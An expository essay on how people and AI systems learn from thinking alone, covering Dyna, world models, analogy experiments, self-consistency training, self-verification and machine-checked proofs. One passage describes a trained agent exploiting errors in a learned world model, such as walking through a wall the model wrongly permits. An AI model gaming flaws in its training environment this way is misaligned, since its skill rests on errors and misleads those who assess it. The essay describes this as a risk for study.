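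1. The agent takes a real action and observes the result.
2. It applies the rule above.
3. It records in its model that this action in this state led to that result.
4. It picks several states and actions that it has tried before, looks up in the model what would happen, and applies the same rule to each imagined step.

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor from A to B to C and then to a goal, where it gets a reward of 1. All its values start at zero, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. On the first walk, the steps from A and B earn no reward and lead to states whose values are still zero, so only the value for C rises, to 0.5. If the agent then imagines the step from B, it looks up that this step leads to C and raises the value for B to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Imagining the step from A then raises the value for A to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.101.

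| | Step from A | Step from B | Step from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one real walk | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After imagining the step from B | 0 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| After also imagining the step from A | 0.101 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| After many more imagined steps | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Without imagined steps, the agent would have to walk the corridor three times before the step from A had any value. One walk supplied all the information about the corridor, but the agent could not use it at A until the value had spread back that far. The imagined steps are a simple example of making stored information usable without adding any new information.

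Dyna has the same problem as the golfer. If someone blocks the passage between B and C, the model will still contain the old result, and every imagined step will reinforce the corridor as a good route. Sutton gave the agent a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time, so that it would go back and check.

Mistakes can also build up when an agent imagines several steps in a row, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe a method called Hallucinated Replay that trains the model to recover from such mistakes. Suppose the agent expects to enter a kitchen but enters a hallway instead, then walks through a door into a garden. An ordinary method would train the model to predict the garden from the hallway. Hallucinated Replay also trains it to predict the garden from the imagined kitchen, so that one wrong prediction does not make the later ones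 wrong too. This has worked in settings where comparable methods struggle. The correction still comes from a real observation, since the agent did walk into the garden.

### Practicing inside a learned world

Dyna's model was little more than a table of past results. Today's equivalents are neural networks called world models, which predict what an agent would see next if it took a given action. A program that plays chess against itself doesn't need one because it has the rules. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained a world model on recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. Their agent, Dreamer 4, then practiced inside the model, without access to the game itself.

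When the researchers then put Dreamer 4 into the real game, it obtained diamonds, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It succeeded in only a small fraction of attempts, but it did better on the easier stages than agents that had only learned to imitate the players in the same recordings. Dreamer 4 received no new outside data during practice, so it gained something from imagined experience alone.

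A learned world also creates a risk that mental practice only partly shares. Training rewards the agent for whatever succeeds in the model, including actions that succeed only because the model is wrong. If the model wrongly lets players walk through a certain wall, a well-trained agent is likely to find that wall. The longer the agent practices without returning to the real environment, the more its skill may depend on such errors.

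### When a language model writes the scenario

A language model can also write a scenario and then train on it. For example, it might write a customer's complaint, the company's reply and the customer's reaction. The reaction corresponds to the prediction that Dyna looks up in its model. The language model generates it from weights that pre-training has adjusted to many written accounts of how people react. So a language model has something like learned dynamics, but it learned them mainly from what people wrote about the consequences of other people's actions, whereas Dyna's model records the consequences of the agent's own actions.

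Dyna's imagined steps change the values of actions but leave its model of the environment alone. A language model, by contrast, normally uses the same weights to write both the reply and the customer's reaction, so training on the whole scenario changes its predictions about customers as well as its own behavior. If training favors scenarios that end happily, the model could learn to predict that customers are easy to please without getting better at pleasing them. To make the training resemble Dyna's, a developer would have to keep the simulated customer fixed, score how each conversation turns out, and train the model only on the replies.

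*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) presents DreamGym, which has this kind of division. One language model acts as an agent on tasks such as using websites, while another reasons about how the website would respond and whether the agent has succeeded. In some environments, agents that practiced only on these simulated responses did as well as agents trained in the real environment. But the simulating model could draw on records of real interactions, so this is an assisted case.

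Text may also leave out much of what makes simulation useful to people, because people are unlikely to write down what they can't put into words. A language model may pick up some of it indirectly, from patterns across many descriptions. But a world model trained on video has better data for problems such as the tilting cups, because a recording of someone pouring a drink shows when the liquid starts to spill, even if nobody described it.

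## Analogy and comparison

When people simulate an event, they work out what will happen in one situation. In an analogy, they draw on a second situation that they understand better. In *Analogy* (2025), the psychologist Dedre Gentner defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. According to structure-mapping theory, people align the two situations by matching similar relations and pairing the things that play the same role in them. They then carry over any part of the shared system that is missing from the less familiar situation.

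Darwin's comparison of selective breeding with change in wild species is an example.

| Breeding pigeons | A wild species |
|---|---|
| The birds in a flock vary by accident | The animals vary by accident (carried over) |
| Young birds inherit some of this variation | Young animals inherit some of this variation |
| The breeder lets only some of the birds reproduce | Hunger, cold and predators let only some of the animals reproduce |
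| Over many generations, the flock changes | Over many generations, the species changes (carried over) |

A pigeon breeder and a hard winter are very different, but they play the same role in this analogy because both affect which animals reproduce. Lombrozo mentions the inference in the first row, that since accidental variation could arise under domestication, it might also arise in nature.

People carry over only some of what they know about the familiar situation. A breeder also gives the birds names, but nobody concludes that wild animals have names. Gentner explains that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system, such as causes and their effects. They leave out the names because names have no effect on how the flock changes. An inference also must not contradict what people already know about the new situation. Even an inference that passes these checks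 can be false, so it is a hypothesis that people still have to test.

Someone who already knows about two situations can learn from an analogy between them by thinking alone, much as the driver did by combining two facts about parking. But they have to think of the two situations together, and experiments suggest that this is the hard part.

### The radiation problem

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a problem about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumor with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays will harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so they add up to a strong dose only where they meet.

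Only 8% of 50 students thought of aiming converging rays at the tumor without help. Others first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it have mines that a large force would set off but a small group would not. So the general divides the army into small groups, which converge on the fortress along different roads at the same time. The fortress corresponds to the tumor and the army to the rays. When the researchers told students that this story might give them hints, 76% proposed at least a partial version of the converging rays.

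Another group read a story with the same fortress, roads and division of the army, but this general was staging a parade that the whole country had to see. Only 49% of these students proposed converging rays. The two stories described the same solution, so the difference suggests that a matching problem also helps.

The attack story also seems to have narrowed people's thinking. Of the students who had no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read about the attack.

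### Having an analogy but not thinking of it

In these experiments the students knew that the story was relevant. To find out whether people would notice this themselves, Gick and Holyoak had 27 others memorize three stories, including the one about the attack, for what seemed to be a separate memory test. After a short break, everyone tried the radiation problem, but Gick and Holyoak told only some of them that one of the stories might help.

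| What people had | Proposed converging rays | People |
|---|---|---|
| No story (earlier experiment) | 8% | 50 |
| The story in memory, no hint | 20% | 15 |
| The story in memory and a hint | 92% | 12 |

The hint did not say which story to use or how it applied. The two groups remembered the attack story about equally well, recalling on average 34 and 32 of its 43 statements. People without the hint therefore had the information they needed, but most did not think to use it. Even the 20% may overstate how many used the story, since two of the three people who solved the problem without a hint said they had not considered the stories.

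These groups were small, but Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* found the same benefit from a hint. According to Pedone et al.'s (2001) summary of Gick and Holyoak's 1980 and 1983 experiments, about 10% of people solve the problem without a story, about 30% solve it after reading one, and roughly another 50% solve it once they get the hint.

This is another case of poor accessibility. The people in the experiment could retell the story when asked, but did not think of it when they were given a question about a tumor. Gentner explains that people tend to be reminded of things that are similar on the surface, so a medical problem is more likely to remind them of another medical problem than of a battle.

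Critics objected that memorizing stories in a laboratory is unlike remembering things in ordinary life, so a later study that Gentner describes used popular films that people had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue a point by analogy in a situation with the same underlying structure as a scene from one of the films. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. Experts are better at retrieving analogies that share only relations, at least in their own field.

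### How close these experiments come to pure cases

Gick and Holyoak chose the fortress story because they knew it would fit, whereas Darwin had to find the analogy with breeding himself. As in most experiments on analogy, the results therefore partly reflect the researchers' choice. Comparing people who got a hint with people who didn't is more informative, because both groups had the story. But the hint also came from the researchers, and it seems to have been just what people lacked.

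Gick and Holyoak came closer to a pure case of learning by thinking when they gave 45 students the general's problem without its solution. Of the 22 who thought of sending small groups down different roads, nine (41%) went on to propose converging rays for the tumor, compared with three of the other 23 (13%). The students had to find the general's solution themselves, but the researchers still chose both problems and suggested using the first to solve the second. The students who solved both may simply have been better at solving problems.

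The same experiment shows how an analogy can mislead. Some students had the general send small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of these 24 then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21. This does not work, because the tumor and the healthy tissue still get the same dose. The researchers had asked for every idea, so some of these students may not have thought theirs would work. Richland and Zhao (2026), in *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications*, warn teachers that a single concrete analogy is more likely to be misunderstood than several carefully aligned comparisons.

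### Comparing groups of robots

Comparing several cases can also reveal a pattern that is hard to see in any one of them. Gentner explains that aligning two cases makes their shared structure more noticeable, and that people may then store it as a general idea, which would not be tied to fortresses or armies.

Edwards, Williams and colleagues studied comparison in *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task*, using the robots that people had sorted by foot shape. All four robots of one type had feet with pointed bottoms, and all four of the other type had feet with flat bottoms. In one experiment, 497 adults studied all eight robots together on a screen for six minutes. Those who compared all the robots of a type were more likely to find a rule that fitted every robot than those who compared them in pairs.

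Someone who compares two robots of the same type may notice that one has triangular feet and the other diamond-shaped feet, and conclude that feet don't matter. With four robots, it is easier to see that all the feet are pointed. In an earlier experiment with 157 adults, prompts to compare pairs of robots made people less likely to find a rule that always worked. Lombrozo describes a study in which people who compared two groups of robots did better than a control group.

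People who explained why the robots belonged to their types did better still. They also reported comparing more than the people asked to compare. Edwards and colleagues conclude that explaining helps partly because it leads people to compare, although this conclusion relies on self-reports.

Zheng and Gentner (2026) found more direct evidence in children. They showed 52 five- and six-year-olds four gardens and asked all of them to explain why the carrots in two of the gardens were sick. Those two gardens both had red soil, but one also had a broken sprinkler and the other a shady tree. Children who could still see all the gardens together were much more likely to settle on the soil as the common cause than children who saw each garden only briefly. The researchers checked whether the children remembered which gardens had sick carrots, to rule out forgetting as the explanation.

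As in most experiments on self-explanation, the learners had the material in front of them or had just seen it, but nobody told them the rule. In the robot experiment, everyone also had the same amount of time, so the benefit came from how they studied the robots. A prompt to compare a whole group may have given learners a clue that its members had something in common.

### A model that writes its own examples

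Language models can align relations when someone gives them both sides of an analogy. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, wrote new puzzles that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. In one, "horse" and "cat" go with four asterisks, "ant" and "bee" with six exclamation marks, and "chicken" with two exclamation marks. The answer for "human" is two asterisks, because the number of symbols matches the number of legs and the type of symbol shows whether the creature is a mammal. The best model did as well as people on these puzzles. On another set, irrelevant lines and changes in the order of the examples hurt the models' performance more than people's, though these models are now several generations old.

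A model comes closer to learning by thinking when it also has to find the analogy. Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, tested a method called analogical prompting. Before solving a problem, the model has to recall a few related but distinct problems and write out their solutions. For example, one question concerned a six-member airline crew who receive three steak and three fish meals at random. What is the probability that both pilots get fish? OpenAI's GPT-3.5 first wrote and solved three problems about drawing colored balls from a bag without putting them back. It then used the same steps for the meals:

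3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

The method improved GPT-3.5's scores slightly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model scored 75.8% with an ordinary chain of thought, 76.7% when the researchers supplied five solved examples, and 77.8% when it wrote its own examples. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the scores were 33.9%, 34.9% and 37.3%, in the same order.

The instruction to recall related problems resembles the hint to use a story, but the model had to come up with the problems itself. It got no answer key or feedback, so this is close to a pure case of learning by thinking. Weaker models gained less from their own examples than from solved problems that the researchers retrieved for them, probably because they couldn't write good examples. Like people who had read about the attack, GPT-3.5 could rely too much on an example. Yasunaga and colleagues blamed this for eight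 of the 50 failures they examined.

However, a model that writes several examples also produces much more text before it answers, and this alone might help. The experiment did not control for this.

### Examples about photosynthesis

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) provided such a control in *Relevant or Random*. Before GPT-3.5 solved a problem, they had it write either relevant examples or various kinds of irrelevant ones, such as questions about how photosynthesis works. They tested it on the two sets of math problems and on five other tasks, mostly involving logic or the order of events.

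| Examples the model wrote | GSM8K | MATH | Other tasks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant problems | 71.5% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| Random problems of the same general type | 75.1% | 36.3% | 60.4% |
| Biology questions | 75.3% | 34.6% | 61.7% |

In mathematics, writing about biology led to better results than writing about related problems. Relevant examples had a small advantage on the other tasks.

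Qin and colleagues did not test the model without any examples, so their results do not show that the biology questions helped. In Yasunaga and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 scored 75.0% on GSM8K with no examples and no instruction to reason step by step, about the same as it scored in Qin's test after writing about biology. This comparison is rough, because the two teams used different samples of problems and perhaps different versions of the model, but it suggests that the biology questions may have made little difference, while the relevant examples did some harm.

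The likely reason is that a problem similar to a hard one also tends to be hard. When the researchers checked 50 examples of each kind that GPT-3.5 had written for MATH, 62% of the relevant ones were correct, compared with 86% of the random math problems. They then replaced GPT-3.5's answers to its examples with mostly correct answers from GPT-4, a stronger model. This raised GPT-3.5's score on a sample of MATH problems from 37.0% to 44.4% with relevant examples, but only from 39.2% to 40.0% with random math problems.

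Qin and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the examples matters, rather than their relevance. But the scores with corrected examples suggest that relevance matters too once the examples are right, at least on hard problems. On the easier GSM8K problems, the corrected examples worked about equally well whether or not they were relevant.

A model cannot solve a word problem about money by structure mapping from a question about photosynthesis, because the two share no useful relations. If relevant and irrelevant examples lead to similar scores, any benefit probably comes from something more general, such as writing out an explanation before answering. The corrected MATH scores are better evidence that GPT-3.5 could use an analogy, but in that test it had help from a stronger model. Without such help, it could benefit from a related problem only if it could solve that problem correctly.

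People responded differently to irrelevant material. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, ten people read an unrelated story about identical twins while working on the radiation problem. One had found the converging-rays solution before reading the story, and none of the other nine found it afterwards, even with a hint to use the story.

### From the context to the weights

Analogical prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has to write new examples for every problem. A developer could try to make a gain last by training the model on its solutions without the examples that came before them, much as Zelikman and colleagues removed the hints from GPT-J's rationales. Qin and colleagues' results suggest a control, which is to train on solutions that followed irrelevant examples. If that worked just as well, the model would not have learned from the analogies.

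A developer could also have a model look for parallels between things it learned from separate documents, write them out and train on them. In principle, this could make useful analogies easier for the model to retrieve later. But the model would need a way to reject false parallels, such as the one between sending soldiers in successive groups and spreading out doses of radiation. Otherwise, it would learn those too.

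## Reasoning and judging one's own answers

Thinking produces bad results as well as good ones, so a model that trained on its own analogies, explanations, imagined events or chains of reasoning would need some way to reject the bad ones. Lombrozo describes reasoning as constructing or evaluating an argument. People are better at evaluating arguments than at constructing them, as long as they think the arguments are someone else's.

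### Judging one's own arguments

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, got people to judge their own arguments without knowing it. Online, 237 people answered five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and writing down their reason. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument, supposedly from another participant. They could then change their minds.

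On one of the problems, the researchers told participants they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's. About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch, and the researchers excluded their results. The rest rejected 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of their own arguments for right ones.

A second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether they were equally critical while writing the arguments. They first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer. Among the people who later missed the switch, 24% who started with a right answer changed it at this stage, as did 20% who started with a wrong one. Writing an argument therefore did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the same arguments later seemed to come from someone else, they rejected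 69% of the bad ones and 43% of the good ones.

These people evidently had some ability to spot a bad argument but did not use it on their own arguments. Trouche and colleagues think this may be efficient in conversation. A speaker can begin with a weak argument and improve it if anyone objects, whereas a listener who accepts weak arguments will often be misled.

The switch itself gave people information, so this isn't a pure case of learning by thinking. The researchers told everyone who had answered wrongly that the right answer was theirs, so these people could reject their own bad argument just by sticking to the answer they thought they had given. Those who had answered correctly faced the opposite pressure, which may be why they rejected so many good arguments. The difference of about 25 percentage points between how often people rejected bad arguments and how often they rejected good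 ones is therefore a better measure of their judgment than the two thirds of bad arguments they rejected.

### Averaging and assessing one's own work

People can also improve an answer without judging it. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess, and averaging helped more after the three-week delay. The second guesses were slightly worse than the first, so people had probably not looked up the answers in the meantime.

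Suppose that each guess contains a constant error *b*, which affects everything the person says on the subject, and a random error with variance σ². The expected squared error is then

*b*² + σ² for one guess, and *b*² + σ²/2 for the average of two,

if the random errors are independent. Averaging reduces the random error but leaves the constant one untouched. Someone who greatly overestimates the number of American airports will probably do so both times. Waiting three weeks may help because people forget their first guess, which makes the second more independent of it.

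Students who assess their own work have a harder task, because they have to find what is wrong with it. *The effect of self-assessment on academic performance and the role of explicitness* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined 98 results from 26 studies in higher education. Self-assessment improved performance by *g* = 0.46 overall. The effect was 0.66 when students also got feedback from other people, such as teachers or classmates, and 0.21 when they did not.

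The lower figure is more relevant to learning by thinking. It may be too high, because Yan and colleagues counted a study as having no feedback unless it reported some. The higher figure includes whatever students learned from the feedback itself, so it is not evidence that feedback made them better judges.

### Why intermediate steps help

People and language models often produce better answers when they reason in steps. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose in *Why think step by step?* that steps help when a learner has met facts in small, overlapping groups. For example, an encyclopedia article about France will name its capital, and an article about Paris will describe the city's climate, but the article about France is unlikely to describe the climate of Paris. A model trained on these articles may do badly if asked directly about the climate of France's capital. If it first writes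 that the capital is Paris, each step connects two things it has seen together.

The same idea works with probabilities. Suppose that heavy snow in the mountains (*A*) tends to raise a river in spring (*B*), and that a high river tends to flood a campsite (*C*). If snow affects the campsite only through the river, then

*P*(*C* | *A*) = Σ *P*(*C* | *B*) · *P*(*B* | *A*),

where the sum covers both a high river and a normal one. If the river runs high after 90% of snowy winters, and the campsite floods in 80% of springs with a high river and 10% of others, the chance of a flood after a snowy winter is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Someone who has seen snow records with river records, and river records with campsite records, can work this out. If they have to answer directly, they can do little better than say how often the campsite floods in general.

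Prystawski and colleagues tested this by training small language models from scratch on artificial data. They built networks of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, in which some variables influenced others. Each training example showed only a few variables from the same part of a network, and certain pairs of related variables never appeared together. The researchers then had the models predict one variable in such a pair from the other.

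The models did this more accurately if they first generated values for the variables in between, even when they had to choose those variables themselves. Generating values for irrelevant variables did not help, so the benefit did not come merely from writing more. Intermediate steps also made little difference when the training examples showed almost all the variables at once. The models' direct predictions were already almost perfect for pairs they had seen together in small groups.

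The experiment used simple artificial worlds, and writing out steps may also help for other reasons, such as breaking up a long calculation. But the result supports the idea that thinking makes stored information usable, and it suggests how self-training could make the gain last. Once a model has written that the climate of France's capital is oceanic, the country and the climate appear together in one text. Training on that text could let the model answer directly next time.

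### Training on the most common answer

Because a model chooses its words partly at random, it can reason differently each time it answers the same question. *Self-consistency* uses this variation: the model answers a question many times, and the most common final answer is chosen. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) points out that the less the answers agree, the less sure the model probably is.

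In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used the most common answer in place of an answer key. They had PaLM-540B, a Google model, write 32 solutions to each question in a large set. One question asked what a family spends on a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees with a 20% tip. Two solutions arrived at $108, while another left out the appetizer and arrived at $96. The researchers kept every solution that ended in the most common answer, whether or not it was correct, and trained the model on them.

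| PaLM-540B on GSM8K | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer, no reasoning | 17.9% | 32.2% |
| One answer with a chain of thought | 56.5% | 73.5% |
| Most common of many answers | 74.4% | 82.1% |

After training, a single attempt was almost as accurate as a vote had been before. The model also got better at answering without written reasoning, so it could now do directly some of what it had previously worked out in steps. It improved on several kinds of questions it had not been trained on, too.

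The researchers supplied the questions and a few worked examples, but no answers to the training questions, so this is a nearly pure case of learning by thinking. In another version, the model wrote its own questions after seeing ten real ones, and its score with a chain of thought rose to 66.2%.

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, applies the same idea to the test questions themselves, again without the correct answers. Each attempt that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The trained model can become more accurate than the votes it learned from, and it is nearly as accurate as a model trained with the correct answers.

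Many of the rewards can be correct even when the vote is wrong. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question whose correct answer is 15. Three of the answers are 12, two are 15, and the other five are all different. The most common answer is 12, so the three answers of 12 get a reward and the two answers of 15 do not. But the other five answers are also wrong, and they correctly get no reward.

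### When the majority is wrong

Voting helps only if the right answer is already ahead. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is right with probability *p* each time. The probability that at least three out of five independent answers are right is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the majority of five is right |
|---|---|
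| 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 30% | 16% |

If training makes the model give the majority answer, it will get better at questions it usually answered correctly and worse at questions it usually answered wrongly.

An average score can hide this. For example, a model might have an 80% chance of being right on three quarters of a test's questions and a 30% chance on the rest. If its accuracy after training matches the table, its overall score will rise from 67.5% to 74.7%, while its score on the hard questions will fall from 30% to 16%.

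With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose mistakes are all different. Mistakes often vary like this in arithmetic, where there are many ways to go wrong. The right answer is less likely to win when many of the wrong answers are the same. A model that had learned the common belief about the ball dropped in a moving train could give the same wrong answer almost every time. As with the two guesses about airports, voting removes random errors but not constant ones.

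Researchers have since run into this problem in practice. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that on complex problems the correct answer is often not the most common. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a common wrong answer earns rewards and so becomes even more common, but checking answers with an outside tool can correct this. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) stays closer to learning from the model's outputs alone by rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong. This should exclude many wrong answers that are the most common only by chance, but a mistake that the model makes almost every time would still be rewarded.

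### The generation-verification gap

A model can do better than count votes if it can recognize a good answer when it sees one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability by how much a model's answers improve when it filters them itself. If *f* is the model that writes the answers and *g* the model that checks them, the generation-verification gap is

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*_g)]) − *J*(*f*).

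*J*(*f*) is the average score of all answers *f* generates. *û*_g is the rating *g* gives each answer, and *w* turns that rating into a weight, such as 1 to keep the answer and 0 to discard it. The first term is then the average score of the kept answers. In self-training, *f* and *g* are the same model.

Suppose that a share *p* of the answers is right, and that the checker passes a share *a* of the right answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those that pass is

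*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, then passes 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, it keeps 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The answers it keeps are 80% right, compared with 60% of all its answers, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If it passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero, however strict it is.

The formula works for people too. In Trouche and colleagues' first experiment, 41% of the people who missed the switch had originally given the right answer. When they then judged their own arguments, presented as someone else's, 54% of the arguments they accepted were for right answers. The information they got from the switch probably contributed to this gap of about 13 points.

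Song and colleagues had models write 128 answers to each question and check each one. How much checking helped varied greatly with the task. On small Sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve, 8.8% of Qwen-2-72B's answers were right, compared with about 26% of the answers it approved. Smaller models in the same family gained almost nothing, apparently because checking a puzzle was also too hard for them. On trivia questions, keeping only approved answers raised accuracy by less than one point, even for the largest of these models. Song and colleagues suggest that a model can't recognize a fact it doesn't know.

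Larger models generally did better relative to their room for improvement. But when the researchers had models rate their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common rating was 10. Combining different kinds of checks, as Lee and Liang did, usually helped. For Qwen-2-72B, the gap was 2.1 to 2.5 points with any one of three checks, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

A model's score can rise after training for reasons other than good checking. In two cases, accuracy rose by more than the gap could explain. Song and colleagues found that the extra gain came from the models learning to put their answers in the format the test required.

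### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

People can often recognize a name on a list that they could not have recalled, and *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports a similar gap in models. The researchers trained eight models on several wordings of each of a set of invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a certain disease, and tested them as they learned. The models could confirm the correct cure and reject a false one before they could name the cure. If training then moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure faster than the ability to recognize it.

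The gap usually closed once a model had seen a fact often enough. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger models, which they tested on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. When there was too little text about an event, the models could neither state the result nor recognize it. With more text they could recognize it, and with still more they could also state it.

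This qualifies Song and colleagues' finding about trivia but does not overturn it, because Davidson and colleagues mostly asked models to judge answers the researchers had supplied, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own. A model may be less likely to reject its own wrong answers because it already treats them as plausible.

Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the invented facts. After further training, the models gave the new cure but still answered that the old one was correct when asked about it. Such a model could not use its own judgment to remove outdated answers from its training text.

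### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer a general explanation of how a model can improve using its own judgments. They accept that self-training cannot create information the model lacks. But a model may contain "hidden knowledge" that is hard to access, and self-training can make it easier to access. They call this sharpening because it concentrates the model's probability on the answers it rates most highly.

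The simplest rating is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer:

*r*(*y* | *x*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*).

A model may not produce its most probable answer, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it is equally likely to continue in three ways, so each of those answers has a probability of 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. After "No" it continues in one particular way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the model always picks the most likely next token, it will start with "Yes" and miss its most probable answer. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable one may require searching through a huge number of possibilities.

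Sharpening does this search in advance. The model writes many answers to each question, keeps the highest-rated one and trains on it. Afterwards it can produce such answers in one attempt, much as the driver only has to work out once that the lot is closed today.

In experiments with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 answers often gave better results than always picking the most likely next token. Training on the chosen answers preserved some of the benefit. But sharpening works only if the model produces good answers often enough to find them. A search through 50 answers will almost never find one with a probability of one in a million. The model's more probable answers also have to be more likely to be correct, because sharpening makes a confidently wrong model more confident in its wrong answers. Huang, Block and colleagues examined one model on competition mathematics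 and found that its correct answers tended to be more probable than its incorrect ones.

### Asking a model to correct itself

A checker that could identify what is wrong with an answer would be more useful than one that only accepts or rejects it. In an early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to find and fix mistakes in their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. The models did not improve, and some got worse because they replaced right answers with wrong ones. Some previous reports of success had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

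In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how models use feedback in words, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) still regard this circularity as the main problem. Self-correction suffers when the model criticizing an answer has the same blind spots as the model that wrote it, and self-criticism can't fix a mistake that comes from missing knowledge. Debate among several copies of a model can help, but copies with the same bias tend to agree on the same mistake. Feedback from outside tools, such as the error message from a program that fails to run, is more reliable, but a model may still misunderstand what caused the error.

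Self-correction works under some conditions. When GPT-4 corrected its answer to a question about 60% of 700, it had a new calculation to compare with its first answer. A model that only rereads its answer may not have one. A more recent method makes mistakes easier to locate. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the model writes one step per paragraph, gives the number of the step where it went wrong, and tries again from there.

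Today's reasoning models also re-examine their work much more than models did in 2023. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to do this through training that scored its final answers, and so rewarded checks that led to right ones. It can correct itself on a new problem without outside help, though it learned how from those outside scores.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a checker can be almost perfect. On November 23, 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row,

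determinant = *ad* − *bc*, permanent = *ad* + *bc*.

For larger grids, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of many products, about 2.4 billion billion of them for a grid with 20 rows. The determinant has a shortcut that needs only a few thousand steps for a grid of that size. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut over ordinary numbers. The number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

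Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps, however convincing the argument sounds. People still have to check that the Lean statement means what they intended, but they don't have to trust the model's judgment of its own reasoning.

Discovering that VP ≠ VNP required no new observations of the world. The result followed from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, yet nobody had known whether it was true. It is an example of reasoning producing new knowledge, which counts against the idea that a model can only repeat what people have written.

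It is not evidence that a model can improve by training on unchecked answers. In the formula for filtering, an exact checker makes *b* zero, since no wrong answer passes. The answers that pass are then all right, however rarely the model succeeds. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem each time it tries, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

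The checker would find the correct proof among thousands of failures, and a developer could safely train the model on it. A majority vote would probably discard it. A model that rated its own proofs might discard it too, if even a few of the wrong ones looked as good. If there were a thousand failures for each correct proof, and the model passed every correct proof and only 1% of the failures, about ten out of every 11 proofs it kept would be wrong.

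A proof checker counts as outside help under the definition of a pure case because it gives feedback. But it differs from the answer key that Zelikman and colleagues used, because it contains only rules and so works as well on a new theorem as on an old one. An answer key can't cover a problem that nobody has solved. A model could in principle apply the same rules as the proof checker itself, though with more risk of error.

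Few other subjects have such a checker. A program can test whether code gives the right output for particular inputs, but it may miss faults the tests don't cover. No program can certify that every step in a historian's explanation of a war or a doctor's diagnosis is correct.

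## Turning a passing thought into lasting knowledge

A proof stays verified once a computer has checked it, but a mathematician who followed every step in March may be unable to reproduce it in June. Someone who forgets a conclusion but remembers what led to it can work it out again, although this takes time and they have to think of doing it.

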